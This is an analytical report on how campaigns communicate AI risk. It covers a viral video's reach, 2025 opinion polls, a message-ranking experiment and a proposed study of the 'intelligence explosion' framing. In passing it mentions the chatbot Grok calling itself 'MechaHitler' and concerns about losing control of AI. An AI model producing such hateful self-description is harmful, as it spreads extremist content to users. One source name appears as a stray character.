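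The video team credited the first video's success to its topic, cinematic look, likeable presenter and story. It also kept testing different titles and thumbnail images after the launch. Its second video, about a real incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", drew 2.7 million views, and the average view covered 35% of it. The speculative first video reached more people, but viewers watched a larger share of the second. Two videos are too few to tell whether the subject made the difference. The first had also been online for three months longer, and the team thought its novelty had helped.

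Viewers seemed to like the *AI 2027* video. About 97% of those who rated it gave it a thumbs-up, and the channel gained roughly 197,000 subscribers. But people who choose to watch and rate a half-hour video about AI aren't typical of the public. Critics in the comments called the video speculative or alarmist, objected to its picture of a contest between the United States and China, or argued that language models only predict text and could never become superintelligent.

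80,000 Hours could not tell who was watching the video or whether it changed what they believed or did. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but had not decided how. Its estimates of the value of an hour's viewing ranged from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading its website. If the true value is near the bottom of that range, a view count is a poor measure of the campaign's success.

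To narrow the range, researchers could invite 2,000 people to take part in an experiment, show the video to a random half, and ask everyone the same questions a month later. This would measure the video's effect on people who were asked to watch it, which may differ from its effect on people who find it themselves.

### Concern and priorities in opinion polls

Polls suggest that many people worry about AI but few consider it a top concern. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Only 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity.

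In the same survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, about 60% have also said they were concerned about people losing control of AI, so this worries about as many people as its effect on jobs does, at least when a pollster raises the subject. Other studies that Trippenbach and colleagues cite have found that the public considers catastrophe unlikely. These findings are compatible, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

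Search data roughly show what people look up unprompted. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement came out, but were very low even then. Britain's international AI safety summit that November had little effect. In August 2025, news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that one tragedy moved the public more than years of warnings about extinction had. That reading is reasonable, but a search may reflect curiosity rather than support for a law, and news coverage can raise search numbers for a few days.

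Trust in the speaker probably matters too. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. Much of the coverage of Anthropic's June report reflected that distrust. Scientific American's headline was *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the report also served as marketing. 龙 quoted an analyst who interpreted Anthropic's message as "let us stay ahead" and expected such statements to encourage every country to invest in AI.

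All these polls date from 2025 or earlier, before the warnings of 2026 and the arguments over data centres. They asked about harms and losing control of AI, so they don't show whether respondents had heard that AI companies use AI to do research, or whether they thought this would speed up progress.

### The message test of October 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers came from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans took part online. The researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and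 vote in the 2024 presidential election.

Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and the least compelling. Participants saw each message three or four times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes small preferences visible because participants have to choose, whereas on a five-point scale they could give every message a four.

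Messages about jobs scored highest overall. All three messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, with most of their support coming from Trump voters and the oldest participants. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk came last.

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics". The theme ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, an exception that matters to a campaign that recruits at universities.

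Before the test, Seismic's June survey had already led the researchers to recommend jobs and children as themes. But they also say that they worry about extinction themselves and that warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail with everyone else.

A larger problem is that the method only ranks messages against one another. If the best of the 18 would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and the worst would persuade 10%, the worst would still rank last despite working nearly as well. A message could also rank first without persuading anyone. Nobody in the test signed anything, and no control group answered the questions without reading the messages. The result is good evidence about which messages Americans found more compelling, but only indirect evidence about whether the messages would lead people to act.

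The researchers' own focus groups are a reason for caution about jobs, the top theme. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs may therefore do well in an on-screen comparison but lead few people to write to Congress.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's score. Without it, participants picked mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of three might have changed the score for existential risk too, though probably not enough to bring it level with jobs.

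Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings of extinction put people off: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that these explanations come from other fields and that they have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They think it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, a real incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face might help people take seriously the danger of losing control of AI, which had seemed too abstract in 2025.

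A speaker can explain that companies use AI to build better AI, and that progress may speed up as a result, without mentioning extinction. The speaker can also connect this message with the theme that did best, "AI might learn your job in months, not years." None of the six themes was about AI research speeding itself up, nor were the headlines about extinction in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so neither study can show that the "intelligence explosion" framing fails with the public.

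Of the three proposed explanations, the one about exponential growth applies most directly to an intelligence explosion. Suppose the longest task that an AI system can complete takes a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After three years it will have doubled nine times, to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Someone who assumes the system gains one hour every four months will expect it to reach only ten hours. That person may understand the wording of a warning and still find it absurd. A communicator can avoid this problem by giving the result, "from an hour's work to three months' work", instead of the growth rate.

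Averages for the whole population may also mislead a campaign that needs only a committed minority. Seismic used its five-country survey to look for groups that were concerned about AI and likely to take part in politics. One group, which it called "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI a great deal and follows the news closely. Its members were twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, they connected that worry with a broader sense of losing control. They might respond to an explanation of automated research that would bore most people.

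Morris warns that predictions of doom might also inspire violence, and mentions a person who attacked Sam Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. One attack can't show how often this happens, but a test that counts only petitions and letters would miss such violence.

### A test of the explosion frame

Researchers would need to give everyone the same facts and change only the frame to learn how the word "explosion" affects readers. Every participant could read Anthropic's figures for the R&D work that AI leads, METR's estimate that the company's pace of progress has roughly doubled, and a statement that specialists disagree about what comes next. Only the headline and the last sentence would differ.

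| Frame | Headline | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Scientists warn of an "intelligence explosion" | An intelligence explosion could squeeze years of AI progress into months. |
| Automated research | AI is taking over AI research | If AI did all the research, years of AI progress could happen in months. |
| Fast progress | AI is improving faster than before | If AI keeps speeding up, years of progress could happen in months. |

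Another group, the control, would read an article on an unrelated subject. Without this group, researchers could learn which frame works best but not whether any frame works better than none.

The questions on understanding should come first because later ones would give away the answers. Researchers could ask participants whether the acceleration from years to months has happened, will happen or might happen, and whether people at Anthropic still take part in the research. They would then know how many came away thinking that an explosion was under way.

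To measure belief, the study would ask each participant for the percentage chance that by 2030 AI will be improving ten times as fast as it does now. Morris's scheme is useful here because it separates how fast the technology improves, how fast people adopt it and how fast it affects their lives. Somebody who expects rapid progress in laboratories but little change at work would answer differently on each of these, and a single question about "the speed of AI" would hide the difference.

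Researchers could measure trust by asking whether the article seemed honest or exaggerated. In every group, half the participants would see the warning attributed to an AI company executive and half would see it attributed to a university scientist. If the explosion frame did badly only when attributed to the executive, the main problem would be the speaker.

Questions about policy should name particular measures, because the frames may affect support for each one differently. "Fast progress" might get as much support as "explosion" for making companies report on automated research, but less for a waiting period between models. Participants should also say which other causes they would give up time or money for, since almost anyone will support a rule that requires nothing of them. The researchers could also offer a link for writing to a member of Congress and count how many people use it.

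Six weeks later, they would ask everyone the same questions again without showing them the article a second time. Some effects would probably have faded, and a few might have grown if participants had noticed related news in the meantime.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 60% of one group supported a reporting rule and 65% of another did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. If a third of the participants didn't answer the second survey, each group would have to start with about 2,200, for a total of nearly 9,000. That is about twice the size of Hoes and Gilardi's largest experiment.

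The best frame would depend on the campaign's goal. A frame whose effect disappears within six weeks could work for an advocate trying to influence a vote in Congress next week, but not for a group that wants voters to question candidates next year. The hardest case would be a frame that won the most support for a reporting rule but also left the most people believing that an intelligence explosion had begun. Opponents could point out the mistake, and some of those supporters might conclude that the campaign had deceived them.
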